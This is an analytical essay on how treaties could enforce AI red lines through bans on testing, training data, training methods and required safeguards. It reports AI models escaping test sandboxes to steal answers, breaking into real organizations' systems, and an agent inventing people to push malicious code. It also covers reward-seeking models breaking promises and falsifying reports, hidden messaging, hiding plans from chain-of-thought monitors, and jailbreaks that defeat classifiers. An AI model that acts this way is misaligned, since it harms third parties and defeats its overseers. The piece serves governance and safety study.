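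### Testing as a form of use

Several incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 undermine the usual assumption behind deployment bans that the danger starts only after testing.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a ban on public release would not have applied to it.

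The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed (Anthropic, 2026).

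The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters.

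AISI cautions that these were a few events under unusual conditions, and that it cannot yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real. It matters more to a drafter that the actions took place during the tests a deployment ban relies on. Banning those tests too would prevent anyone from finding out which models are dangerous, but exempting them altogether would permit the conditions in which these incidents happened.

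A workable exemption would allow testing only under conditions an inspector can check, such as a closed network and live monitoring. These conditions would have to apply to government testers as well as companies. A check of the network settings could have revealed Anthropic's open connection, and a ban on internet access would have prohibited AISI's setup. Neither measure would have been enough at OpenAI, where the test environment had no direct internet access and the models got out through a flaw nobody knew about.

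### A rule for choosing the stage

A drafter should place the ban at the earliest stage where someone can recognize a violation, then check that this stage comes before the harm can happen.

The ban should apply to training if a developer can recognize the forbidden project from its training inputs, and to use if only tests can reveal the danger. A ban on use should cover the first use by anyone, including the company's own employees, with an exception for contained testing. Publishing the weights needs a separate check because it can't be undone. If the tests are too dangerous or too unreliable, the drafter has to base the ban on training inputs, even though they are only a proxy for the danger.

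Under this rule, the Beijing line on weapons suits a ban on deployment, since testers can measure how much a model helps people develop weapons before outsiders get access to it. The line on copying and self-improvement has to apply inside the company, because a model could cross it there without any public release. Deceiving regulators is the hardest case for a deployment ban, because a model that can consistently mislead its testers may also pass their tests. A drafter would have to look for something to prohibit in training.

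A ban that starts with first use might read: "No developer may let anyone, including its own staff, run a model whose training used more than the agreed amount of compute, except in a registered test facility, until the developer has given the inspectorate the required test results." An inspector could use access logs and filing dates to establish who ran the model, where and when, and whether the results had arrived by then. The inspector would not have to judge whether the results were good enough, but this means a company could file alarming results and still run the model. To prevent that, the drafter would have to set a passing score or give someone the power to refuse permission.

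## Banning hazardous training data

The most literal way to turn the Beijing red line on weapons into a training rule is to ban developers from training models on listed categories of dangerous biological, chemical or nuclear information. Developers choose most of their training data before a run starts, and an inspector can examine the files. The ban is still only a proxy for preventing dangerous abilities, since a model may acquire one without the listed material, or train on some of it and learn little.

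### From a category to a filter

A treaty can name a category of banned data in a few words, but most of the judgment goes into deciding which of the hundreds of millions of documents in a modern training corpus belong to it. Companies could not make that decision alone for nuclear material, because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, developed through a public-private partnership to screen conversations about nuclear topics. Real conversations often fell into gray areas that are hard to reproduce in artificial test examples.

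Whoever writes the list could also use it to suppress information unrelated to weapons. *Position* (2026) warns that data filtering makes it possible to suppress targeted information, and that even simple keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events. States could reduce this risk by limiting the list to weapons and requiring several governments to agree to each addition.

A filter then applies the list to the corpus. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter in unusual detail. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total, stayed in the corpus without further checks. A classifier trained on 198,184 examples labeled by experts and an AI model then scored the rest, and the filter removed anything above a set threshold. Filtering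 took a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the final model.

Lowering the threshold removes more dangerous text but also more ordinary science. In the Anthropic study *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that an aggressive filter did most of its damage in chemistry and biology. They also found that a classifier's test scores can mislead. The classifier that did best on sample documents made the filter worse when they added it as a second step, perhaps because an AI model had written the samples and real documents looked different. A treaty body should therefore approve a filter only after seeing how models trained on the data it leaves perform.

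An inspector can't check any of this unless the developer logs each document's source, digital fingerprint and filter score, along with the filter's version and threshold. Current practice is far from that. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how much.

The rule might read: "No developer may train a model on a document that the agreed filter scores above the agreed threshold, and every developer must log the source, fingerprint and score of each document it uses." An inspector can record as fact which filter the developer ran, what scores it gave and whether the log is complete. Choosing the labeled examples and the threshold takes judgment, and states would have to settle both before any inspection. If an expert later finds a dangerous document that scored below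 the threshold, the developer has still complied, and the remedy is to improve the filter.

### What filtering did to language models

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). Some models were trained on the full corpus and others on a filtered one. The strictest filter removed every document containing the key terms, about 8 percent of the main corpus. The team then tested the models with multiple-choice biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They showed no loss of general knowledge.

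The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models held out far better than models with safeguards added after training, which in earlier studies had usually failed within a few hundred steps. These attacks ran to 10,000 steps, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs only about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands, and expect good data to be the harder thing to get. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 building the test questions and the document collection.

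Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and tested them on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering cut the score from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so filtering removed about a third of the score above chance, with no significant loss on harmless tests. But even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of these weapons, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

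In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a safer test subject, trying to keep models from learning it while leaving their knowledge of biology intact. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing. When they removed individual tokens instead, it did about as well as one trained with a seven-thousandth. A ban that covers only whole documents could therefore miss much of the benefit. Filtering also worked better on larger models, at least up to 1.8 billion weights, but even a small rise in labeling errors weakened it sharply. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses.

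A flat ban would outlaw some newer safeguards that use the hazardous text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the corpus and also interrupted training with steps that push the model toward predicting medical text badly. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to bring a model with a billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead trains the model to use hazardous knowledge only when the operator's software inserts a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. A drafter could exempt suppression steps like those in *DETER*, since they serve the same purpose as the ban. An exemption for marked knowledge is harder to justify, because anyone who obtains the weights can also insert the marker.

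O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity. If they are right, a data ban would suit the red line on weapons but do little about deception or power seeking. Chen and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest removing papers that describe how an AI might deceive or sabotage, but their experiment did not test that approach.

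### Biological models and the price of fine-tuning

Some AI models train on DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations or to design molecules. They are smaller than leading language models, and developers usually publish their weights. Filtering of their training data is easier to inspect than filtering of text, because public databases already label each sequence by its source organism. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the exclusion rules for two well-known models. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open removed viral sequences and anything on an official list of controlled pathogens and toxins. An inspector could check compliance with either rule largely by comparing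 labels.

Black and colleagues then fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 genomes of human viruses and tested it on a virus that was not in its training data. On a prediction task with potential for misuse, the original model did no better than chance (0.5) and the fine-tuned model scored 0.59. An existing specialized tool scored 0.8, so fine-tuning recovered only part of the capability an attacker might want.

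How much capability fine-tuning restores depends on how closely the new data matches what the developer withheld. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on close relatives of a withheld virus. In under an hour on one chip, the model could predict that virus's sequences as well as it predicted ordinary training material. With more distant relatives, one test showed partial improvement after much longer training and another showed none. But they could also extract useful predictions about viruses from the model's internal calculations without any fine-tuning.

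Neither study could compare its filtered model with an unfiltered version of the same model. Maiwald and colleagues, a team from the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, trained both versions at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins, and the gap grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but under $80 even for the largest. The team trained only one model of each kind, and their tests measure skill at prediction, which may not translate into an ability to cause harm.

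When both the weights and the withheld data are public, excluding the data from training delays misuse very little. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers without stopping them. However, when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of virus, the models lost capability mostly on those families. This means the models were not simply inferring the missing part from the rest, which makes it worthwhile for regulators to control the data itself.

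### Grading data and guarding the top grade

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, which rise with the danger of what a model could learn from the data. Level 0 covers the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers data from which a model could learn the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and providers would log who used it. Users of Level 2 data would need accredited identities, and users of Level 3 data would need approval for each use. Level 4 covers data on virus variants that are more dangerous than the natural forms.

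For the top two levels, scientists would work in secure research environments. They would send their programs to run where the data is held, and only results that had passed a check could leave. If someone trained a model on the most hazardous material, its weights would stay in the environment. This would be much better for an inspector than searching a company's corpus, because the logs would record who had used the data and no legitimate copy would leave the environment.

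The proposal applies only to new data, since nobody can recall what is already public. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the riskiest experiments. Scientists running other experiments would classify their own data before collecting it and submit the classification to a local committee. They could appeal, and the rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

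Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for subjective decisions, and they criticize existing US policy for requiring scientists to judge what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce. But their own levels use the same phrase to describe what the data would enable a model to learn. They acknowledge this gap and want the Board to replace these descriptions with named virus families, data types and quantities, which an inspector could check. The levels also rest on the assumption that a model needs data closely related to the skill in question, but some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive.

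Controls could also slow research when it is most urgent. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) asks how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but somebody would first have to decide that the outbreak is significant, and early data may be most useful before that decision. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), which argues for access limits in the journal *Science*, calls for governments to reassess them regularly.

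### What a data ban misses

A model that never trained on a document can still use it if someone supplies it later. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions, each with a paper abstract containing the answer, and the models did well. A method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful topics stopped models from using the abstracts this way, but it failed when attackers also fine-tuned the model. The added danger may be small, since a person who can find the document can also read it. But a capable model might explain the document or combine it with others, and only a trial with human users could measure how much that helps.

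Models may also learn some of what the ban is meant to exclude from data it permits. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the ban would allow, and this closed 63 percent of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations. A drafter could widen the list of banned data, but it would then cover more and more ordinary biology. The same knowledge helps people design vaccines, and a general-purpose model that lacks it is less useful to hospitals and public health agencies.

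A developer could also use an older, unfiltered model to write new text on a banned subject. A list of forbidden sources or fingerprints would not catch this synthetic data, though a filter that checks content might. Bloomfield and colleagues include some computer-generated data in their levels, such as protein structures predicted by a model, and a ban on text would need similar wording to cover synthetic text.

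The list itself could help an attacker, because detailed entries show what specialists consider most dangerous. States could publish broad categories and keep the detailed entries confidential, though smaller developers would then need a secure way to use the filter. Filtering also gathers all the matching documents in one place, so developers would have to delete them or lock them away. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had removed.

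### Checking a corpus without revealing it

Companies treat their training data as a trade secret, and some of it is private or under copyright, but an inspectorate can check the data without taking a copy. The developer deposits a fingerprint of the whole corpus before training, so that it cannot swap files later. The inspectors then run the agreed filter on the developer's premises and take away only the scores. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their corpus with little compute, so inspectors could check every document this way.

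Because filters make mistakes, experts should also read a random sample of the documents that pass. Suppose the filtered corpus has 500 million documents and *h* of them are hazardous. The probability that a randomly drawn document is not hazardous is 1 − *h*/500,000,000, so the probability that a sample of *n* documents contains no hazardous documents is (1 − *h*/500,000,000)^*n*.

| Hazardous documents | Share of corpus | Chance that a sample of 10,000 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
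|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 1 percent | Almost zero | About 300 |
| 24,453 | 0.005 percent | 61 percent | About 61,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 percent | 98 percent | About 1.5 million |

The middle row is based on the number of documents that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their own models. To be fairly sure of finding one hazardous document, experts would need to read a sample that takes about 2,000 hours at two minutes a document. Sampling can show that a filter generally works well, but not that it caught every hazardous document.

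The checks so far cover only the corpus that the developer declared. Inspectors must also confirm that the developer used that corpus, and nothing else, to produce the weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a procedure for establishing which data produced the weights a Proof-of-Training-Data. In one such procedure, the developer commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use and saves copies of the weights along the way. The verifier reruns some stretches of training between saved copies and compares the results. Because models temporarily fit recent training data unusually well, the verifier can also test whether a given document was in the latest batch. These checks caught every attack then known from earlier research on such proofs.

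The verifier needs access to the weights to do this. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests using a trusted third party under a legal duty of secrecy. Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for trust. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it fine-tuned a model on approved data without revealing the data.

A developer could hide hazardous data from an inspector who reruns only part of the training. If a run of 550 billion tokens were divided into 1,000 equal stretches, the 305 million tokens from the fine-tuning attack would fit inside one of them. An inspector who reran 50 stretches at random would have a 5 percent chance of picking that one. The developer could also spread the material thinly across the whole run, and each stretch might then differ too little from the declared version to fail the comparison.

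Confirming 90 percent of a corpus is therefore very different from confirming all of it. The 90 percent that Baker and colleagues had in mind reflects the limits of measurement, so a developer could choose what goes into the unexplained tenth. In a run of 550 billion tokens, that tenth is 180 times the size of the fine-tuning attack. If inspectors instead chose the 90 percent at random, hiding anything would be very risky, since even three hazardous documents would all escape only once in a thousand times.

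*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats proving that a developer did not use a particular dataset as a problem for future research. It also notes that Choi and colleagues' method does not work when the developer cannot know all the data before training, as in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the text it learns from. For reinforcement learning, inspectors would have to rely on logs of the developer's training tasks and run the filter on the model's answers.

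## Banning training methods that may produce deception or power-seeking

A ban on certain training data may not address the Beijing red lines on deception and power-seeking, so a drafter who wants to cover them during training has to look at what developers reward and what they let a model do.

### A ban on training a model to deceive

If developers were banned from training models to deceive, an inspector could recognize some violations in a developer's files, such as a reward for every answer that fools a reader. But the ban would also cover some harmless projects, such as training a model to play poker, which requires learning to bluff.

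A bigger problem is that models learn to deceive even when nobody wants them to. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, the most common failures are simple deceptions, such as a model pretending to have completed a task. The company trained GPT-5 to admit its limits instead, and reports that this reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A ban on training aimed at deception would not cover this behavior, and a ban on any training that produces deception might put every leading developer in breach. A proposed ban on training aimed at self-replication would likewise not cover self-replication that developers did not intend.

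The rule would also stop useful research. Safety researchers deliberately train models to misbehave to check whether their methods detect the misbehavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a new measurement on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tasks. These models provided an independent check because the team had not built them.

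Redwood's training rewarded any solution that passed automatic tests, however the model reached it. A company building an ordinary coding assistant might do the same and accidentally produce a model that cheats. An inspector comparing the two sets of training code could find little difference, because they differ mainly in what the developers intended.

A treaty could exempt research without asking inspectors to judge intentions. Developers would register a deliberately deceptive model before training it, keep it in a closed facility and delete it by a set date. Inspectors could check all of this, but the ban would then cover only deliberately training such a model without registering it. The ban could still matter if a company secretly builds a model to serve the company's interests instead of its users'. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that experts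 at a London meeting in December 2025 called this "secret loyalty".

### Reinforcement learning and pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, the grader is whatever scores a model's attempts. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader checks for and producing it. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically.

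To tell them apart, the team took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a programming job in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise.

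| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it thought would score well. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator. They also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and European Union law, changed much less. This suggests that later versions had not simply become better at absorbing any belief, though the trend was weak or mixed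 on some tasks.

Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. When the team varied what the models believed about the grader, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted 33 percentage points toward the grader's preference, and the version Redwood trained with rewards for cheating shifted 86. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 shifted 2 points, and its cheating version shifted 15.

Banning reinforcement learning with an automatic grader would stop much of the industry's current work, and the evidence against the practice, which comes from one run of one family of models, is too thin to justify that. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. That result is also inconclusive, because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust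 their method extensively and warn that a negative result on a new model may only reflect a poor setup.

A narrower rule could ban rewarding a model for cheating. Developers often do not know which successes were cheats, so the rule would have to depend on what they do know, for example by requiring a company to stop a training run once its own records show that the grader is rewarding cheats. An inspector could then compare the date of the first report of rewarded cheating with the date the run stopped. But a company could avoid the duty by not looking for cheating.

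Requiring safety training might not help either. Højmark and colleagues suspect that a reward-seeking model may learn from such training what the safety grader rewards, then behave differently when no grader is present.

### Why a trait spreads during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) addresses the more general question of why reinforcement learning makes some traits more common. In it, Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the training pressures behind these changes. They tested it on several training setups.

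The reasoning resembles natural selection. Independently of van der Weij's team, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. If the trait itself does not change as training passes it on, the equation is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here *z* is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, *w* is how much training reinforces that attempt, and a bar marks an average. The trait spreads if attempts that show it tend to earn more reward, even if the trait didn't cause the higher reward. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on school mathematics for 20 steps and tracked features of its internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with correct answers indicated whether it would increase or decrease, but the size of the change varied.

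A trait's starting frequency matters as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much weight a behavior gains from each batch of training:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

In this formula, π is the share of attempts that show the behavior, Ā is their average score advantage, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. If two behaviors have the same advantage, one that appears in 10 percent of attempts is reinforced ten times as fast as one that appears in 1 percent. So two companies could use the same tasks and grader, and only one might end up with a deceptive model, because its model deceived more often at the start. A ban on the recipe would also penalize the other company, even though its model did not become deceptive.

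The framework from van der Weij and colleagues also predicts that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier and much simpler model of the same process, helps explain why. A model improves at a trick for one kind of task mainly by practicing that kind of task, but it can practice thinking about the grader on every kind. In simulations, even a habit that was very rare at the start could win out if the tasks were varied enough. *Physics of RL* stresses that its assumptions are unrealistic, including that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not.

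A cap on the variety of tasks in a training run would be a poor rule, even though an inspector could check it by counting the kinds of task. Variety makes a general-purpose model useful. Developers also rely on it for safety, because they usually correct unwanted behavior by adding training situations in which that behavior fails.

Neither Højmark's team nor van der Weij's has identified a training practice precise enough to prohibit. Based on the mathematics, a treaty could forbid training on any set of tasks in which deceptive attempts score higher, on average, than honest ones. Inspectors could calculate these averages in minutes, but only after someone had classified the attempts as deceptive or honest, and a ban on methods was supposed to avoid that judgment.

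Power-seeking raises the same difficulty. Apollo Research argues that when companies use AI agents for research, agents with more computing power are more likely to produce results that earn a reward. Training would then favor agents that acquire computing power, even though the training code contains no reference to it. The effect should be stronger in weeks-long projects than in a 20-minute coding task. A treaty could cap the length of training tasks, and inspectors could check the length in the logs. But a cap would hold back the long-running agents that companies most want to build.

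### The bans discussed at the Athens Roundtable

Other proposals limit what developers let a model do, without changing the reward. Experts discussed several of them at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London on December 4, 2025. The session on red lines had 76 participants from 16 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government AI institutes. The Future Society, which published the anonymized results, says the proposals had notable support but not full consensus.

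Participants discussed an outright ban on models that update their own weights in real time, because they feared the capabilities of such models would grow faster than people could monitor them. An inspector could take digital fingerprints of the weights in use at two different times. If the fingerprints differed, the company would have to show who approved the new version. The ban would have to be limited to models in use, because every training run updates weights without anyone approving each step. Even then, it would prohibit ordinary products such as spam filters that learn from each day's messages, unless the drafter exempted small models.

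The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed objected to a red line on self-improvement mainly because self-improvement is continuous. Companies already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit would look arbitrary. Some also thought that enforcing one would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Comparing fingerprints is far less intrusive, but it would not reveal that a model with fixed weights was helping to build its successor.

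Another proposal would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to large financial and cloud computing services. This comes closest to making the line on power-seeking a facial prohibition. If an AI agent rented more servers, an inspector would need to establish only whether the company had given it an account that allowed this, not why the agent did it. The inspector could check account permissions, payment details and access logs, once negotiators had set numerical thresholds for "large" and "advanced".

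The restriction would seriously disrupt ordinary work, because companies use agents to find faults in data centers, start experiments and pay suppliers. Participants considered letting AI recommend such actions while a person carries them out. An inspector could then check that a named person was responsible for each action. But when discussing weapons, participants noted that it is hard to verify that the person is doing more than rubber-stamping the machine's decision. They also expected some governments to resist limits on AI in power grids and water systems, because slow adoption has economic costs.

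They also objected that a capable model might get around the restrictions by finding a weakness in its hosting environment or persuading people to act for it. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment greatly strengthens this objection. Permission records show an inspector what the company allowed, but a model may have done more.

The ban on covert communication is the hardest of the three to check because it concerns steganography, the hiding of messages inside output that would look ordinary to an inspector reading the logs. One version forbids models to develop or use hidden channels, and a stricter one forbids deploying any model capable of doing so. Participants described such signals as nearly impossible to detect with conventional monitoring, and doubted that current tools could expose a model that behaves differently when it is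 watched.

A drafter could instead require that all messages between agents pass through a channel that keeps a readable copy. Inspectors could check the network for other routes. The requirement would stop agents from exchanging encrypted or purely numerical data, which some legitimate systems need, and agents could still hide messages inside readable ones. The stricter version might ban every leading model, since a capable language model can probably learn a simple code.

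Participants expected politics to weaken any red line on loss of control. They thought a universal rule would need the United States and China to cooperate. They also thought governments and companies would cite national security to pass off superficial human oversight as compliance.

### Leaving the written reasoning alone

The London participants also called for mandatory monitoring of models' chains of thought. This works only if a model writes down what it is actually doing, and a developer can unintentionally undermine that. If the grader lowers a model's score whenever it writes that it plans to cheat, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by hiding its plan. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study whose title refers to "the risks of promoting obfuscation". Some researchers therefore propose that developers not train directly on a model's written reasoning.

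Such a rule could preserve the kind of reasoning seen in the late version of o3. That reasoning often made the model's choice to break its promise explicit, so readers could see that the model had not simply misunderstood. A company could keep its reinforcement learning, its tasks and its grader for final answers, so the rule would be much less burdensome than a ban on any of them.

The first objection to the rule is that a model's written reasoning leaves out a lot. In one set of tests, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 percent, so they sometimes acted to please it without mentioning it. Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the action that follows often doesn't match. The rule would also stop a developer who finds a plan to deceive in the reasoning from training it away.

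A broad version of the ban would stop much ordinary work. Developers fine-tune models on worked examples that include reasoning, and some penalize reasoning that runs too long. Højmark and colleagues trained some of their research models on reasoning they had rewritten. A drafter could allow worked examples and forbid only scoring the reasoning, but a developer could then use edited examples to teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning.

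The rule might read, for example, "No developer may adjust a model's weights using a score that depends on the model's written reasoning." An inspector could use the training code and logs to establish which text each grader received and which scores the training program used. Deciding what counts as written reasoning would take judgment when an agent also keeps notes, comments on its code and sends messages to other agents. The rule would also ban penalties for long reasoning unless the treaty exempted them.

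Even full compliance would not guarantee honest reasoning, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding the answer can also change the reasoning. A company could also comply by building a model that reasons internally without writing its reasoning down, which would leave overseers with less to read than they have now.

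## Requiring safeguards against misuse

A drafter can also turn the Beijing line on weapons into a rule that lets developers build a model with dangerous knowledge, as long as they keep that knowledge from people who would misuse it. Anthropic already applies this principle by offering one model in two forms. Mythos 5 has no safeguards, and Anthropic thinks it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. When its classifiers detect a request about hacking, they pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill.

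This approach does little to enforce the red lines on deception and power-seeking, because the safeguards mainly screen user requests and a model may mislead its overseers without a user asking it to.

### What an auditor can see

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. An auditor can find the training examples and logs, but only testing shows whether the model refuses. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of a sample of attack prompts, and refusal training reduced this only to about 14 percent. Some newer models do much better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra without the company's other safeguards withstood 98 percent of a set of attacks seeking the most dangerous biological help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood 10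 percent. OpenAI had generated the attacks to beat earlier models, which exaggerates the difference, but an auditor who checked only for refusal training would have passed both models.

Developers can also use classifiers to block user requests, model answers or both when they look dangerous. In the sample used by Sharma and colleagues, a classifier on requests cut harmful answers to 2 percent, and adding one on answers cut them to 0.5 percent. An auditor can confirm which classifier is running, at what threshold, and whether every product sends its traffic through it. Coverage can vary. OpenAI, for example, does not run its monitor for misaligned behavior on one of the interfaces outside programmers use. Testers still have to measure how much a classifier misses.

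Account monitoring looks for users who repeatedly attempt misuse. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a set threshold may go to automated or human review, and the company may then restrict or ban it. An auditor can count and time the reviews and bans, but cannot tell from the logs how many dangerous users stayed below the threshold. OpenAI expects some attackers to split a harmful project into harmless-looking steps across several accounts, and inspectors could use decoy accounts to test whether the company detects this. Where a company has promised not to retain customers' data, there may be little to audit.

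Identity checks let a company give vetted customers capabilities it withholds from the public. Under OpenAI's program for security professionals, Astra completed 92 percent of tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of a software flaw, compared with 2.4 percent under the ordinary safeguards. An auditor can sample customer files to confirm that the company did its checks, but would have to submit fake applications to learn whether an impostor could pass them. Restricting access to specialized biological tools may also protect less than it once did. The nonprofit SecureBio used a version of Astra without refusals to rebuild biological AI models from the papers describing them, and across six tasks the rebuilt models reached 83 percent of the published performance.

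All these protections fail if someone steals the weights. An auditor can confirm that a company encrypts the weights, limits who can open them and restricts what can leave its network, but someone has to attempt a theft to find out whether these measures would stop a capable thief.

### Three forms of rule

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most of the dangerous requests in a field. A drafter could use that term to write a safeguard rule in three ways. The wordings here are illustrations.

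| Form | Specimen rule | What an inspector records as fact | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a named safeguard | "Every developer must run a weapons classifier on all requests and answers." | Whether the classifier is running | Very little |
| Meet a measured standard | "No developer may offer a covered model until accredited testers have attacked it for 100 hours without finding a universal jailbreak." | Who tested, for how long, and the result | Which questions to ask, and which answers count as harmful |
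| Argue that the risk is acceptable | "No developer may offer a covered model until the regulator accepts its case that the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable." | Whether the regulator accepted the case | Whether the case is convincing, and how much risk is acceptable |

If a rule only names a safeguard, a developer can comply without preventing much misuse. The developer chooses the score above which its classifier blocks a request, and if it wants to please customers, it can set that score so high that the classifier blocks almost nothing. Writing the score into the treaty would not help much, because the same score means different things for different classifiers.

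Such a rule can also lock in an outdated design. Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that got past both, and a replacement that reads each answer together with the request. Testers found serious weaknesses in the replacement less than half as often as in the 2025 system. A treaty that had named the 2025 design would have required companies to keep using the weaker system.

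A standard based on measurement avoids both problems, but negotiators must agree on what counts as failure. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight questions about weapons and recorded a serious vulnerability when an attack got answers to more than five. Each answer had to meet at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI required an attack to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Under either definition, an attack that worked on only one crucial question would not count.

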